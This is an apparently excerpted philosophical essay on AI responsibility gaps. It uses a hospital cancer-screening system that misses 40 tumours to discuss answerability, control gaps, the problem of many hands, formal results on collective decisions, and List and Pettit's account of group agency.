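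Tigard draws on David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three such practices. We attribute an action to a person when we treat it as showing what she is like. We hold her answerable when we demand her reasons, and accountable when we blame or punish her. Somebody may have to give reasons even if nobody is a suitable target for blame. A patient could ask the hospital why no doctor checked her scan. She might conclude from the answer that the managers care more about costs than about patients, without blaming any of them for the missed tumour.

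Da Silva doubts that an explanation can replace redress, and points out that if there are several kinds of responsibility, there may also be several kinds of responsibility gap. Tigard could reply that we should stop looking for someone to blame once we have a full explanation, but a patient who thinks someone wronged her will want to know why she should stop.

Oimann and Tollon describe a more general difficulty for Strawson's followers. Young children would not become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. The usual answer is that blame must be fitting as well as common. But if blame is fitting only when the person had control and could have foreseen the harm, Tigard seems to need an argument like Himmelreich's after all. If something else makes blame fitting, he has to explain what it is.

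### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the debate should focus less on missing blame and more on missing control. They define a control gap as a mismatch between the causal control an agent exercises and the moral control, or responsiveness to moral reasons, that it should have or at least imitate. If a hospital lets the screening system decide on its own whom to send home, the system determines what happens to patients without responding to moral reasons. This puts patients at risk even if no one has been harmed yet.

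Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to close control gaps, which means reducing the risk to a morally acceptable level. They suggest four ways of doing this: turning the machine into a moral agent, putting it under meaningful human control, engineering it to be safer, and social control. Nobody knows how to turn a screening system into a moral agent, but a hospital could have doctors check some of the results, or ask the developer to make the system flag more of the doubtful scans. If people neglect this duty and a patient is harmed as a result, they are indirectly to blame. Even if they fulfil it, some risk will usually remain, and somebody will sometimes be harmed. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and recommends replacing it with more precise ones. One of these, "control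 misalignment", seems close to a control gap.

### Where the defenders disagree

Himmelreich holds a commander responsible for a risk, whereas those who rely on tracing hold her responsible for the deaths themselves. Königs also seems to disagree with Veluwenkamp and Hindriks about harms that nobody caused through carelessness. He allows that these may be responsibility gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny it. This may be mostly a disagreement about words, since, according to Champagne, Königs says that if a gap is by definition a problem, he would deny that there are any gaps.

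The disagreement about who is responsible has more practical consequences. Himmelreich concentrates on the commander, while Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point to the designers, manufacturers and regulators who make an autonomous machine possible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concentrates on the user. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the chapter counts the car's occupant as a candidate for punishment because she knew such accidents can happen.

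This seems too harsh. A bus passenger also knows that buses sometimes hit cyclists. The car's occupant may have had no way to judge its safety and no precaution to take except not using it, whereas the manufacturer had test results and could have changed the design. If negligence is a failure to take reasonable precautions, we should look first at the people who were able to take them. In the case of the 40 patients, those people are mainly the developer and the hospital's managers.

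### A hospital that took care

Suppose the hospital ran a trial before buying the screening system and found that the system would miss some cancers its doctors would have caught, but fewer cancers overall. Whether the hospital took due care then depends on what else it could have done for the 40.

The hospital could have found all 40 cancers by having doctors read every scan as well. Suppose also that the hospital screened 200,000 people, including the 1,000 with cancer. Ignoring false alarms, the system cleared 199,120 scans, so doctors would have had to read almost 5,000 of them for each of the 40 cancers, compared with 250 scans for each cancer found when doctors alone read them. If the doctors could do much more good in another department, the hospital has a strong defence.

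But suppose the system also ranks scans by how suspicious they look, and that 30 of the 40 cancers were among the 20,000 most suspicious scans that it cleared. Doctors rereading those 20,000 scans would have found one more cancer for every 670 or so. If the managers knew this, had doctors available and did nothing, the 30 patients could accuse them of negligence. The managers could not defend themselves by saying that the system had reduced the total number of misses, because the hospital could have had that benefit and found these 30 cancers too.

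If no such safeguard was worth its cost, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably say that nobody is to blame. Himmelreich's mountain rescue suggests that the hospital is still answerable. The 80 patients whom both the system and the doctors would have missed are like the climber, who would have died anyway, while the 40 are like the ranger, who would have lived if the commander had decided differently. But the ranger knew the rescue was risky, while many patients don't know how a hospital reads its scans. So the hospital probably owes the 40 a fuller explanation than the commander owes the ranger's family. It should explain why it chose a system it knew would fail some people its doctors would have helped, and perhaps apologise. A hospital that took due care is therefore answerable to the 40 but not blameworthy.

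### The harm to this patient

One of the 40 may still object that the hospital has answered for taking a risk and not for what happened to her. A second hospital might have bought the same system with the same care and, by extraordinary luck, missed nobody whom its doctors would have caught. The two hospitals took the same risk, so on Himmelreich's view they seem equally responsible, although only the first has patients who were worse off. His own definition of a responsibility gap also creates a problem. If the drone's commander is responsible for the risk but not for the bombing of these soldiers, nobody seems to be responsible for the bombing, and there is a gap after all.

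Himmelreich replies that our intuitions are clear about whether the commander has to answer to others, but not about what she is responsible for. We say that the killer is responsible for the death of the person his machine happened to kill, and this may be true because he controlled whether one of the two would die. Similarly, we can say that the hospital is responsible for missing this patient's tumour because it chose a risk and the missed tumour is one of the results. This entitles her to an explanation, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. Tracing does not show this either if the hospital's choice was justified, because there was then no earlier fault to trace the harm to. It can extend blame from John's unread booklet to Mary's broken arm because throwing away the booklet was a fault.

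The best reply to the patient is that nobody has escaped blame for wronging her. It can look as if the hospital has avoided blame by replacing a doctor with a program, because a doctor who overlooked one of these tumours would probably have been at fault. But she would have been at fault for not looking properly, not simply for missing the tumour. If she had looked as carefully as anyone could expect, she would have had an excuse. Similarly, when the system misses the tumour, it may be that nobody was careless. The patient has still suffered a serious harm, and she may have a claim to compensation that does not depend on blame.

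This reply is less convincing when many people were each slightly careless. Suppose the developer tested the system on somewhat fewer scanners than she should have, the managers read her report too quickly, and the overseeing doctor mentioned her doubts only once. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that an organisation can do wrong through many lapses that are each too small to warrant blame, though they deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. Each person in the example could have foreseen missed cancers and taken more care, but it is not obvious that their small faults add up to the blame that harm to 40 patients seems to warrant.

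## The view that responsibility is spread over many people

Small faults that do not seem to add up to a large one are an old problem in the theory of government. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson thought that the two usual answers distort responsibility. The hierarchical answer blames whoever is at the top, so the hospital's director would answer for every missed tumour, even those she could have done nothing about. The collective answer blames the organisation or everyone in it, including people who had no involvement with the screening system. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted knowingly and freely.

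Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in the 1990s. Groups and companies write most software, so one person can rarely answer for all of it. She described three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. All four barriers could arise in the case of the 40 patients. Many people worked on the system, everyone expected some misses, the doctor can say that the system cleared the scan, and the contract may limit what the developer has to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nissenbaum was more interested in answerability than in who must pay.

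Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gaps people attribute to AI are older problems. The argument depends on what kind of agent an AI system is, and Llorca Albareda's 2024 extended abstract considers three possibilities. If the system is a moral agent that can be responsible, we have to ask how a collective that includes it could be responsible. If it is a moral agent that cannot be responsible, or is not a moral agent, only the humans can be responsible, which is the older problem of many hands. Llorca Albareda accepts that some things are new. People now have to answer for huge databases and for the criteria they use in training, and AI systems are more numerous and widespread than earlier technologies.

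This seems true of most hospitals but may not be true in general. Suppose a radiologist builds a program by herself from her own old scans and uses it only in her own practice, and it misses a tumour in a way nobody could have foreseen. Only one person is involved, yet Matthias would still say that she lacked control. Llorca Albareda could answer that she was either careless or unlucky, but that reply belongs to the view that developers and deployers remain responsible, and it does not depend on many people being involved.

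In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) warn against concluding too quickly that no individual is responsible when people act together. They criticise Thompson for doing so, as well as Philip Pettit, who claims that a group can be responsible for something even if none of its members is. Whether their criticism is right depends on what makes a member of a group responsible, which several recent papers define exactly.

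### Three people approve a system

In his 1969 paper on alternative possibilities, Harry Frankfurt attacks the principle that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, turn this principle into a definition for group decisions. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the way to it, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If nobody had such a strategy, there is a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use the same idea and define diffusion as two or more people being responsible for the same outcome. In psychology, diffusion instead concerns how responsible people feel.

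Suppose three people vote by secret ballot on whether the hospital should adopt the screening system, and all three vote yes. Under majority rule, none of them could have stopped the adoption alone, because the other two votes were enough. If approval has to be unanimous, each of them could have stopped it. If one person decides and the others only advise her, only she could have stopped it. The table also shows who is responsible if all three vote no.

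| Rule | All vote yes, and the hospital adopts the system | All vote no, and the hospital rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | Nobody (gap) | Nobody (gap) |
| Unanimity | All three (diffusion) | Nobody (gap) |
| One person decides | That person | That person |

If the hospital rejects the system, doctors working alone would miss 80 more cancers for every 1,000. Under unanimity, anyone can block the system but nobody can ensure that the hospital adopts it, so nobody is responsible for those 80 missed cancers. Naumov and Tao find the same pattern in the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles. The President must give the order, and two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible. If the country is under attack and the President does not order retaliation, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because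 the President could not have been sure that both officers would turn their keys.

Naumov and Tao's definition is strict. When a system is approved by two votes to one, either of the people who voted yes would have stopped it by voting no, so most of us would say that she could have prevented it. Under the definition she could not, because nothing guaranteed that the others would vote as they did. If the three vote openly in turn and the first two disagree, the third knows that her vote will decide the matter, so she is responsible. If the first two both vote yes, the gap in responsibility remains.

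Whether a fixed order helps can depend on who goes last. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men. The judges will disqualify the team unless at least one man wears the same colour as Ann. There are three colours, and if everyone chooses separately, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she does not.

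No order removes every gap. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner is later found to be innocent, neither is responsible for the execution on this definition, because neither could have guaranteed clemency. A hospital would create a similar gap if it recalled a patient only when two doctors both asked. If one doctor's request were enough, both would be responsible for a tumour that both overlooked.

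It is hard to believe that two doctors who carelessly overlook the same tumour are responsible under one rule and not under the other. Jiang and Naumov mention another sense of responsibility, "seeing to it", in which the board and the governor are both responsible because each did something that was enough to ensure the execution. The two doctors are also responsible in this sense.

### Elected dictators

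Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure for making a yes-or-no decision has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship". In such a procedure, however the decision goes, there is a moment at which one person, who need not always be the same, can guarantee either outcome. The theorem assumes that everybody knows what has happened so far, although several people may act at once. In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. The dean is always responsible, even for what the committee decides, because she could have decided the question herself, and the committee members are never responsible. The same would be true of a hospital director who let a committee choose the screening system.

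One half of the proof is easy. If somebody could have guaranteed either outcome, she could have prevented the one that occurred. For the other half, suppose a procedure has no gaps, but a decision can be completed without anyone ever having the power to guarantee either outcome. Since there are no gaps, somebody must at some point be able to guarantee one of the outcomes. Take the first such point, and suppose Ann can guarantee rejection there. She cannot guarantee approval as well, and nobody else can guarantee it, since Ann could stop them. From then on, Ann can keep to actions that guarantee rejection, and there is at least one way the others could act so that nobody ever gains the power to guarantee approval. The decision then ends in a rejection that nobody could have prevented. This is a gap, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure has none.

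The theorem fails when there are more than two options. Suppose a director strikes one of three rival systems off a list, and a doctor then picks one of the other two. The director could have prevented the choice of any given system by striking it off, so there is never a gap, but nobody can choose freely among all three.

The definition of responsibility also has to change when people lack information. If Bob draws the short one of two straws, he could have prevented this by drawing the other, but he did not know which was short. Naumov and Tao therefore count a person as responsible only if she also knew how to prevent the outcome. Under this definition, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if, however the decision goes, somebody at some point knows how to bring about either outcome. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Every procedure without gaps must have a person who knows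 how to bring about one of the outcomes and is able to bring about the other, perhaps without knowing how, but having such a person does not always prevent gaps.

The overseeing doctor seems to be in Bob's position, because she could have overruled the system on the right scan but did not know which scan it was. But she did know that she could avoid missing this tumour by recalling every patient for further tests. If those tests would have found it, she is responsible for the missed tumour by Naumov and Tao's definition. She is not responsible if the outcome in question is an error of any kind, including a false alarm, because recalling everyone would have produced thousands of errors. Before blaming her, most people would want to know whether recalling everyone would have been reasonable, and the definition leaves this out.

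Diffusion is also hard to avoid. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider decisions in which people act one after another and know all earlier actions. They prove that if two people are never responsible for the same outcome, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship. When only two people take part, avoiding diffusion requires that one of them be able to force any outcome from the start.

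The developer and the hospital are two such parties, if we treat each as a single agent. The developer decides whether to release the system, and the hospital then decides whether to buy it. Neither can bring the system into use alone, so the theorem implies that diffusion must occur somewhere. It occurs when the hospital uses the system, because either party could have prevented this.

The reverse does not hold, since an elected dictatorship can still have diffusion. In the United States, Congress can override the President's veto. If it fails to do so, Congress and the President are both responsible for the bill's failure, although Congress had the power to pass it throughout. The theorem does not cover secret ballots, because people vote without knowing how the others have voted. A majority vote by secret ballot has no diffusion and no dictator, but it does have gaps.

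Checking an existing procedure can also be laborious. Jiang and Naumov study procedures in which each person acts once, in a fixed order. They prove that deciding whether such a procedure is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete, and that deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists do not expect to find a fast general method for either kind of problem. If five people each say yes or no, there are only 32 combinations to check, but each additional person doubles the number.

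### Responsibility for the gap itself

In another paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov suggest a way to find somebody responsible even when there is a gap. They imagine two factories beside a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant, when 15 would kill the fish. Factory A decides first and dumps its pollutant. It is not responsible for the dead fish, because it could not have guaranteed their survival when B might have dumped its own. B is not responsible either, because it could not have saved them. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any dead fish, so A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility.

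There can also be a gap at the second level, someone may be responsible for that gap, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* people each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at one of the first *n* levels.

Second-order responsibility is easy to recognise in organisations. If a conference chair never assigns a reviewer to a paper, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for the lack of a reviewer. Similarly, if the hospital gave nobody the job of rereading negative scans, no doctor neglected a duty to reread them, and the patients should ask the manager why they left the job unassigned.

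The factory example is less convincing. Factory A poured enough poison into the river to kill the fish, and its only excuse is that factory B might have done the same. We would not accept that excuse from a person who poisoned a neighbour's well. The formal results identify who had the power to prevent an outcome, which helps in designing procedures, but they do not show that everyone else is innocent.

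### Three judges and three criteria

A group can also reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose three judges are deciding whether a hospital should adopt a screening system. They agree to approve it only if it is accurate, works on the hospital's scanners and is affordable. They vote on each criterion separately, and the majority decides each one. If each judge thinks the system fails just one criterion, and each has a different one in mind, every criterion passes by two votes to one and the group approves a system that all three judges would reject.

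| | Accurate? | Works on the scanners? | Affordable? | Should the hospital adopt it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a panel of judges approves a system for a hospital even though every judge thinks the hospital should reject it. This is an example of the discursive dilemma, and it can happen when the judges don't vote directly on whether to adopt the system. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that a group can be an agent in its own right and bear responsibility for what its members did not want.

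No judge could have guaranteed a rejection, because one vote cannot decide a criterion when the other two judges agree, so there is a gap by Naumov and Tao's definition. But given how the others voted, any judge could have blocked the system by lying. For example, if Judge A had falsely said that the system would not work on the scanners, the majority on that criterion would have been against it.

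*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) uses a looser definition because hardly anyone in such a group can guarantee anything. Jiang and Naumov explain that, on this definition, a person could have done otherwise if she did not take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. Judge A could have made approval less likely by voting no on all three criteria, so she may be responsible. This seems hard on someone who was asked for her honest opinion and gave it.

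Braham and van Hees also describe fragmented responsibility, in which some of those responsible are responsible for different features of the outcome. Judge A might be responsible for the finding that the system works on the scanners, for example, and Judge B for the finding that it is accurate. They prove that if a group whose members all judge the options at the same time by agreed criteria has neither gaps nor fragmented responsibility, one person must be dictating its decisions. The theorem depends on their own definition of responsibility, and it does not imply that every hospital committee must have one person dictating its decisions.

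Fragmentation is not obviously bad. If the system fails on older scanners, it is useful to know which two judges said it would work on them, even if nobody is responsible for the whole decision. Those judges will probably give a patient a better explanation than a chair who decided everything but knew little about scanners.

### An abundance of responsible people

Kiener draws the opposite conclusion from the large number of contributors. He thinks the problem with AI is that too many people are responsible. By responsibility he means answerability, and he argues that a person is answerable for a harm if

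1. she caused it or contributed to it, and
2. she had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener calls this strict answerability because it does not require any fault. His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, despite driving as carefully as anyone could. He caused the child's death, and like all drivers he had a duty to guard against accidents. The parents can therefore demand that he explain what happened, assure them that he took care and acknowledge his part in it. He owes them this even if they already know that he did nothing wrong. But he can clear himself of blame by showing that he took care, whereas under strict liability he would still be liable.

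Shoemaker would disagree, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. Kiener bases his case for strict answerability on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If a mother had good reason to take her children to the beach today but could not, she should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener thinks that the driver, whose precautions failed to protect the child, likewise has to do the next best thing. If he said that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect for the parents and hurt them further. Kiener claims that strict answerability best explains what the driver ought to do, but he does not claim that this is a proof.

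One could accept that the driver would be callous to walk away but doubt that he is responsible, because a passer-by who refused to tell the parents what she had seen would be callous too. Kiener answers that a witness only reports what happened, while the driver has to give reasons for what he did. Those reasons do seem to be part of what the parents want from him.

Next, Kiener asks what happens when several people contribute to a crash. In his examples, Carol develops the software of a self-driving car, Dan uses the car, and neither is at fault.

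| Type of case | What happens | Who is answerable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overdetermination | Carol's software and Dan's settings both make the car accelerate, and either would have been enough to cause the crash. | Carol and Dan |
| Pre-emption | Dan's settings make the car accelerate. If they had not, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done so. | Dan |
| Joint causation | Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan's fuel-saving tyres grip badly, and the car skids. Neither would have caused the crash alone. | Carol and Dan |

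When both are answerable for a crash, Kiener argues, neither is less responsible just because the other is responsible too. This follows Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is divided into smaller shares as more people join in. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully though not solely responsible, and neither can offer the other's shot as an excuse.

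Joint causation is harder, and Kiener thinks it is the usual case with AI. Sara Bernstein argues that people are responsible only in proportion to what they contributed. Kiener objects that she confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing it. If it takes two bullets to kill the man, each assassin partly caused his death, but there is no separate part of the death for each to answer for.

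Even if responsibility is proportionate to contribution, how much each person contributed depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy, an assassin whose bullet was enough to kill by itself contributed more than one whose bullet killed only in combination with another. If it means making a difference to the outcome, the second assassin contributed more, because his victim would have survived without his bullet. Kiener concludes that none of this affects whether somebody is answerable. It may affect how strong that person's duty to answer is, and whom the victims should ask first.

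The committee's vote to approve the screening system fits none of the cases in the table. All three members voted in favour when two votes would have been enough, so no single vote was sufficient or necessary. But each vote was a necessary part of a pair that was sufficient, and many philosophers would say that this makes it a contribution. If Kiener agrees, all three members are answerable for their decision, although Naumov and Tao count none of them as responsible. Kiener's answer is more useful to a patient who wants to know why the hospital bought the system.

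It is less clear who is answerable to the 40 patients. A self-driving car injures somebody, whereas the screening system fails to detect an existing disease, and Kiener does not discuss whether people are responsible for what they fail to do. He could reply that the hospital also acted by telling these patients that their scans were clear, which may have led some of them to ignore symptoms.

Kiener also assumes that everyone who helps to develop or use an AI system has a general duty to guard against the harms it is likely to cause. It is hard to accept that this duty extends to a data supplier who labelled some scans years ago and never learned how they were used. It would also be hard to find out whether her labels contributed to a particular missed tumour. Kiener's view is more plausible if it relies on the specific duties he describes, which depend on a person's role and skills. The developer,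 the managers and the overseeing doctor all had such duties.

### Whom to ask

Kiener thinks that if so many people are answerable, holding them all answerable is not feasible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes a similar problem in law, where several parties may be liable and each may escape liability. Kiener suggests that somebody could volunteer, so that others could hold her answerable without injustice.

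Giving an answer is usually much less of a burden than being punished, which makes the dilemma less serious. The developer can write one account of its tests for all 40 patients. A patient can fairly ask the hospital's managers first, because they chose the system and can tell her whom to ask next. But it would be unfair if every patient questioned only the overseeing doctor because hers was the only name they knew.

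Da Silva lists compensation, apologies and explanations among the things that responsibility gaps can make hard to get. Strict answerability can provide an explanation and perhaps an apology, but not compensation. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* proposes conditions for when somebody should be available to address a harm, including that there is no other way to achieve the purpose. An insurance fund could pay the 40 without making any particular person responsible, but paying them would not explain why nobody found their cancers.

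The explanations may also disappoint them. Kiener says that when the lorry driver was clearly not at fault, it may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. That answer might comfort the child's parents, but a patient who hears it from an engineer, a manager and a doctor still will not know why nobody found her tumour. If each explains only their own part, none may mention that nobody was rereading the negative scans, so somebody has to compare their answers and look for what is missing.

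Such answers could do some good even if nobody was at fault. The lorry driver, as Kiener describes him, has no reason to drive differently in future. But the hospital will screen more people next month, and it may decide to start rereading the most suspicious negative scans after having to explain why it did not.

Some people will object that no number of explanations will supply the missing blame. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if we need the kind of responsibility that is missing. He thinks that once people answer to one another fairly, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal that somebody was at fault. He also predicts that this practice would encourage people to take care, but he gives no evidence for this, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry about excuses suggests the opposite.

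The answers might well show that the developer, the managers and the doctor were each slightly careless. If Zimmerman is right, the others' faults neither excuse each person nor make her own fault worse, so each is slightly to blame, whether 40 patients were harmed or 400. Anyone who thinks the 40 are owed more than this mild blame will have to find something else to blame, perhaps the hospital itself.

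## The view that the organisation or the AI system is responsible

A patient may say that the hospital ignored a risk even if she doubts that anyone there did anything very wrong. Philip Pettit thinks such a claim can be literally true. In 2007 he argued that some organisations bear responsibility in their own right, and that recognising this is "the only possible way to guard against" responsibility gaps (quoted in Da Silva). Pettit and Christian List developed the theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and List later applied it to AI.

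Pettit's main example is the ferry that sank in the English Channel. If the company itself was at fault for its sloppy procedures, the small faults of its employees don't have to account for the whole disaster. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in 1986 because a component failed in unusually cold weather. NASA's risk assessment had not identified the danger, and List thinks one might see this mainly as a failure of the organisation.

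### How an organisation can be an agent

List's definition of an agent is close to Köhler's: it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both. He argues that some organisations are agents in this sense:

1. We cannot make sense of what certain organisations do without treating them as agents.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has the property.
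3. We therefore have a provisional reason to think that these organisations really are agents.

We use the second premise to justify believing in gravity. List supports the first by pointing out that economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents that maximise profit. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, even though the workers act together.

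A hospital's beliefs can differ from those of its members. In the earlier example, three judges voted on each criterion separately, and the majority votes approved a screening system that all three would have rejected. A hospital that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself by accepting that the system met every criterion for adoption and still refusing to adopt it. To be consistent, it has to overrule its members on at least one question. If it follows them on the three criteria, it reaches a judgement about adoption that no member shares.

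Not everyone accepts this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to methodological individualists, who hold that facts about individuals can in principle explain all social phenomena. They could say that the three judges' opinions and their voting rule fully explain the approval. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

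For the 40 patients, whether the hospital is really an agent may matter less than whether blaming it adds anything to blaming its staff. Sometimes it does. If nobody had the job of rereading negative scans, and each manager reasonably believed that another department had arranged it, it could be fair to criticise the hospital for not having these scans reread, even if no individual manager deserved much blame.

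### Pettit's conditions and the hospital

As Da Silva summarises them, Pettit's three conditions for responsibility are:

- *Value relevance*: the agent acts autonomously and faces a choice in which something of moral importance is at stake.
- *Value judgement*: it can judge its options morally and has access to the evidence it needs to do so.
- *Value sensitivity*: it has enough control to act on that judgement.

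An ordinary hospital seems to meet all three conditions. It could rely on doctors, the system, or both, and this choice affected whose cancer it would find. It probably has an ethics committee that can weigh missed cancers against false alarms, and it could have paid for a trial with second readings. If the committee concluded that doctors should reread some negative scans, the hospital could give them the time.

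Pettit calls such organisations "conversable" because we can challenge what they do and they can respond to our reasons. List argues that how an organisation manages to respond doesn't matter, so a hospital can count as responding to reasons even if it does so only because its staff do.

A worse problem is that a badly run hospital might not meet the conditions for responsibility. If it has no ethics committee, and nobody with authority over screening reads the reports of missed cancers, it may be unable to judge its own conduct or change it. It would then escape the blame that a better hospital would bear. This is a problem for Pettit, because the ferry company's checks and management were so poor that it might not meet the conditions either. List proposes that regulators should license powerful organisations for high-stakes work only if their procedures make them capable of bearing responsibility.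 That might prevent such cases, but it would not help the patients of a hospital that is already badly run. They could blame only the people who set it up that way or failed to change it.

Treating the hospital as an agent also does not mean that there is always something to blame, because an organisation, like a person, can have a justification for what it did. Pettit's view is most useful when the fault lies in how people's work fits together.

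### Punishing the hospital and excusing its staff

Da Silva points out that a corporation feels no pain, so blaming it cannot satisfy somebody who wants to see the guilty suffer. List suggests sanctions against its assets or its permission to operate. A fine could hurt future patients more than anybody who was at fault, especially in a public hospital. A regulator could instead forbid the hospital to use the system until it arranges for doctors to reread the most suspicious negative scans. This would protect people but leave Danaher's retribution gap open.

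The theory accounts better for apologies. Da Silva doubts that a new chief executive can genuinely apologise for something in which she played no part. If the hospital itself was at fault, she can apologise on its behalf without claiming to be at fault herself. The patient may still want to hear from the people who made the decision, and the hospital's apology does not excuse them from explaining their decision.

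Another worry is that managers will be only too pleased to hear that the hospital is to blame. List does not think this lets them off. He distinguishes three kinds of role that can make a member responsible for what an organisation does:

| Role | In List's account | In the hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enacting | A manager or official who acts for the organisation knowingly, willingly and without coercion | The manager who signs the contract for the screening system |
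| Authorising | A director, owner or regulator, for example | The board that approves the purchase |
| Designing | A founder or policy maker, for example | Whoever decides that negative results need no second reading |

Someone who only contributed causally, such as a clerk who filed the contract, is not responsible on this account. The hospital's responsibility does not reduce the manager's. But an investigator who finds the hospital at fault may not bother to find out who designed its procedures.

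Moen raises the opposite objection. According to Da Silva, Moen thinks that supposed gap cases, properly described, usually involve particular people who had enough control to be fully responsible. If so, there is no need to blame the hospital as well. This is plausible if one manager hid the results of the trial, but much less so if dozens of people each made a small, understandable mistake.

### From organisations to AI systems

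List thinks that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. An animal is an agent made of living tissue, a robot can be one made of electronics, and a company can be one made of people. He suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, with people in place of circuits. Anyone who accepts that a company can be responsible should therefore accept that an AI system could be, at least in principle.

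List answers the objection that only humans can be responsible for what AI systems do, because humans build and run them. He compares the makers of a machine to the parents of adult children, as Sparrow and Champagne also do. Matthias thinks that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer, and List disagrees. But List thinks that a system may still do something we would have blamed a human for, even if everyone involved was diligent.

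List acknowledges that what an organisation's members think and do determines what it thinks and does, whereas engineers only cause an AI system to work as it does. He thinks this makes the system more independent of humans than an organisation is. However, a hospital handling a complaint can draw on its members' moral understanding. An AI system has no members, so it would need some moral understanding of its own. List agrees that an AI system would have to respond to reasons in some other way, and he does not claim that any existing system can.

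He is mainly interested in systems that make high-stakes decisions fairly independently, and says that more limited ones may be no more than advanced tools. The screening program is hard to classify. It looks like a tool in a hospital where doctors also read every scan, but in one where the overseeing doctor lets every negative result stand, it in effect decides who goes home without further tests. Since the program is the same in both, its independence in the second hospital comes from how that hospital uses it, and the hospital can hardly cite this independence as an excuse.

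### Whether a screening system can be responsible

The screening system at best partly meets Pettit's first condition. Whether it clears or flags a scan matters morally, but the program may have no goals, and so may not be an agent facing a choice. The developer may have used the goal of finding tumours only to adjust the program's weights during training.

The program fails the other two conditions. It cannot judge whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm. The developer or the hospital makes that judgement when setting how suspicious a scan must look before the program flags it. The program also cannot reconsider. If a patient's daughter explains what a missed tumour has done to her family, a doctor can decide to check similar scans more carefully, but the program cannot take her explanation as input.

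One could lower the requirements for moral agency. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without free will or a mind. On their account, one chooses which observable features to consider and then sets a threshold on them. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil insofar as they violate it. In a later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, Floridi restates this "mind-less morality" and adds that moral agents need not have responsibility either.

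Suppose the threshold is that the system must never clear a patient whose cancer a doctor would have found, and the system clears 40 such patients. The hospital then has a reason to correct the system or stop using it, and can do so without deciding whether the system has a mind. But these violations do not make the system blameworthy. Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate moral agency from responsibility. They evaluate what the system does and leave open who should answer for it.

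*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* defends the stricter view that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings, because praise and punishment are rational responses only to something that can feel, for example, pride and shame. If this is right, it also counts against Pettit, since few people think that a hospital itself feels shame, beyond any that its staff feel. A defender of group responsibility can reply that people who blame also demand reasons and changes in conduct, and that a hospital can provide both. This reply does not support holding the screening system responsible, because the system can provide neither.

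Humans and machines might also bear responsibility together. Hyungrae Noh has proposed distributing it over both. The agenda of the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* includes a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group agent made up of humans and AI can be blameworthy. The hospital and its screening system might be such a group. If the hospital wrongly writes to a patient that her scan is clear, she can hold the hospital answerable for the false statement even though the program that produced the result is not responsible for anything, much as she could if the error came from a faulty blood test.

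### Accepting liability beforehand

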